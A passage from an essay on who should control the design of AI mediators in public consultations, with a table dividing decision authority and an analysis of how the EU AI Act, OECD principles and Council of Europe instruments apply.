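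Much of a mediator's work is easy to reverse, because a council that has kept the residents' opinions and rankings can rerun it. The council cannot so easily undo the first statement's effect on people who have read it, and it cannot undo a decision it has already acted on. Somebody also has to notice the mistake and ask for a change. The low rate of revision on Habermolt suggests that hardly anyone may use a right to correct the record, in which case the right does little. A council could partly address this by letting every design choice expire at the end of a consultation, so that someone has to defend the prompt and the rule before using them again.

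The remaining option is to divide the decisions so that no single body controls them all. The table gives one possible division, based on who can understand each choice and who might gain from abusing it.

| Decision | Possible holder | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Convener, after participants have had a chance to propose changes | The convener has to act on the answer |
| The model and its training data | Developer, with tests by an independent body | Few others can do the work |
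| The prompts | Independent operator, who publishes them beforehand | The convener has a stake in the wording |
| The candidate statements | Mediator and participants | Participants can add an option the model missed |
| The aggregation rule | Participants, before they know one another's opinions | The choice is easy to explain, and nobody can yet tell whom it favours |
| When the process stops | Participants, by majority vote | They know whether the text still misrepresents them |
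| The use of the result | Convener, with a public reply | Voters can hold it responsible |

Dividing the decisions doesn't divide power equally. Whoever controls the drafts can defeat the purpose of a voting rule without changing it, as in the earlier example with statements A, B and C. So the right to add a statement, which Habermolt gives to users' agents, may be worth more to participants than the right to choose the voting rule.

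It can also be unclear who is responsible when a statement turns out to be slanted. The operator can blame the model, the developer can blame the prompt, and the council can blame the operator and the developer. A public list of who made each decision would help, and so would a single official required to answer complaints.

Somebody still has to draw up the division, so the regress is not fully resolved. The most practical way to end it is probably to have an elected council adopt the division as a standing rule, well before any particular consultation. The council is not neutral, but at that stage it knows less about which rule would suit it, and voters can replace it. For a discussion among five residents that only informs the council, publishing the prompt and the rule may be enough. An independent operator is worth the expense when officials have promised to follow the result or when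 the result would be hard to undo.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, the last of which is the administration of justice and democratic processes. Point 8(b) covers systems intended for "influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote in one. It leaves out systems whose output people do not see directly, such as tools for organising a campaign. The purpose, according to Recital 62, is to address undue outside interference with the right to vote and harm to democracy and the rule of law.

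A consultation mediator meets part of this description, because participants read its statements and so are directly exposed to its output. But a consultation is normally neither an election nor a referendum, even if participants rank statements on a ballot, and the mediator is usually not intended to influence one. *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, quotes the Commission's draft guidelines as requiring a system to be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it". DeepMind's mediator may have contributed to a 12-point shift of opinion on asylum, but under this test the shift alone would not make it high-risk.

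The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* does not mention consultation or deliberation tools in its examples of systems that fall inside or outside the rules. The nearest example outside the rules is a system that a sociological agency uses to collect, analyse and present information objectively, provided that its only function is to inform. An opinion map for a council seems to fit that description. The nearest example inside the rules is a voting advice application, which asks people about their political views and recommends the closest party or candidate. A personalised reward model is technically similar because it predicts which statement a resident will prefer, but it does not recommend anyone to vote for. The Commission says its examples are not exhaustive, so the absence of mediators does not establish whether the rules cover them.

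Most consultation mediators therefore probably fall outside point 8(b). A mediator could come under it if its provider intended it to affect a real vote. For example, before a referendum on letting people vote at 16, a campaign group might offer online discussions in which the mediator's statements gently lead people towards "yes". The provider would intend the mediator to influence the referendum, and voters would read its output.

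If Takahiro Anno's Tokyo campaign had taken place in the EU, the rules might have covered only part of its use of AI. The Commission excludes systems that help a campaign choose which topics to focus on, so Anno's use of Talk to the City to sort suggestions for his manifesto would probably be exempt. It includes virtual spokespeople that talk with voters to win support for a candidate or policy, so the rules might cover the copy of his voice that people could telephone.

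Point 8 also mentions alternative dispute resolution, which usually includes mediation. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, point 8(a) covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case, and systems used "in a similar way" to settle disputes out of court. An AI mediator that assessed two neighbours' legal rights over a fence could qualify, but one that drafts a statement on the voting age does not apply the law to a particular case.

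Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider defines a system's intended purpose and must assess it before putting the system on the market. Adding a human facilitator does not change that purpose. A provider also cannot avoid a high-risk classification by splitting a system into parts, because the Commission would assess parts that work together as one system. Annex III's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, and the Commission can extend it only through a formal legal procedure.

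A council that builds a mediator from a commercial chatbot faces more uncertainty. The draft guidelines exclude general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards against influencing elections. EPD takes this to mean that a chatbot without such safeguards could count as a voting advice tool, and asks the Commission to say so more clearly. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

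The high-risk duties for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026. Even then, the duties would only partly settle who should have authority over a mediator's design. The European Commission describes them as ensuring that a system performs accurately and as intended, and that its provider has dealt with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A mediator can perform as its provider intended even if the participants had no say in what it was intended to do.

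Article 50 of the Act is more likely to matter to an ordinary consultation. If an organisation publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest, it must disclose that AI generated the text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Residents might therefore learn that a model wrote a report without being told who wrote the prompt.

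### Official guidance and practitioners' proposals

The OECD's principles for deliberative processes set a higher standard of openness than this, though they are not binding. Under them, an authority should publish the design of the process and its materials, disclose who paid for it, and commit to responding to the recommendations. The OECD wrote the principles before language models could draft group statements, but "the design of the process" can reasonably include prompts and aggregation rules. On that reading, a council that adopted the principles would have to publish information missing from the accounts of Bowling Green and Camden.

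The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a recommendation on deliberative democracy in 2023, but it is also not binding. The Council's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it to take measures to protect democratic processes, including people's ability to form opinions freely. This duty extends beyond elections and referendums, unlike point 8(b) of the AI Act, so it could apply to a public authority whose mediator slants what residents read about one another. But each state chooses its own measures, and the convention has no rule on who should control a mediator's design.

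Recent proposals from researchers and practitioners are also fairly general. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* sets out four principles: preserve people's agency and autonomy, encourage mutual respect, promote equality and inclusiveness, and support active citizenship without replacing it. It calls on machine learning researchers to build systems that meet these aims and to judge the systems by the quality of discussion rather than by how much people use them. This would give developers better goals, but developers would still decide how to interpret them.

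The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public deliberation on AI policy, invites others to help design the process. In September 2026 it scheduled workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to create a toolkit for community assemblies. The organisers still choose the workshops' format, and the toolkit is for discussing AI policy in general, not for governing mediators. But a similar toolkit for mediators could give towns a few tested aggregation rules and sample prompts, with a worked example of whom each one favours. A town could then hold an informed discussion about its mediator in an evening, without having to invent the options.
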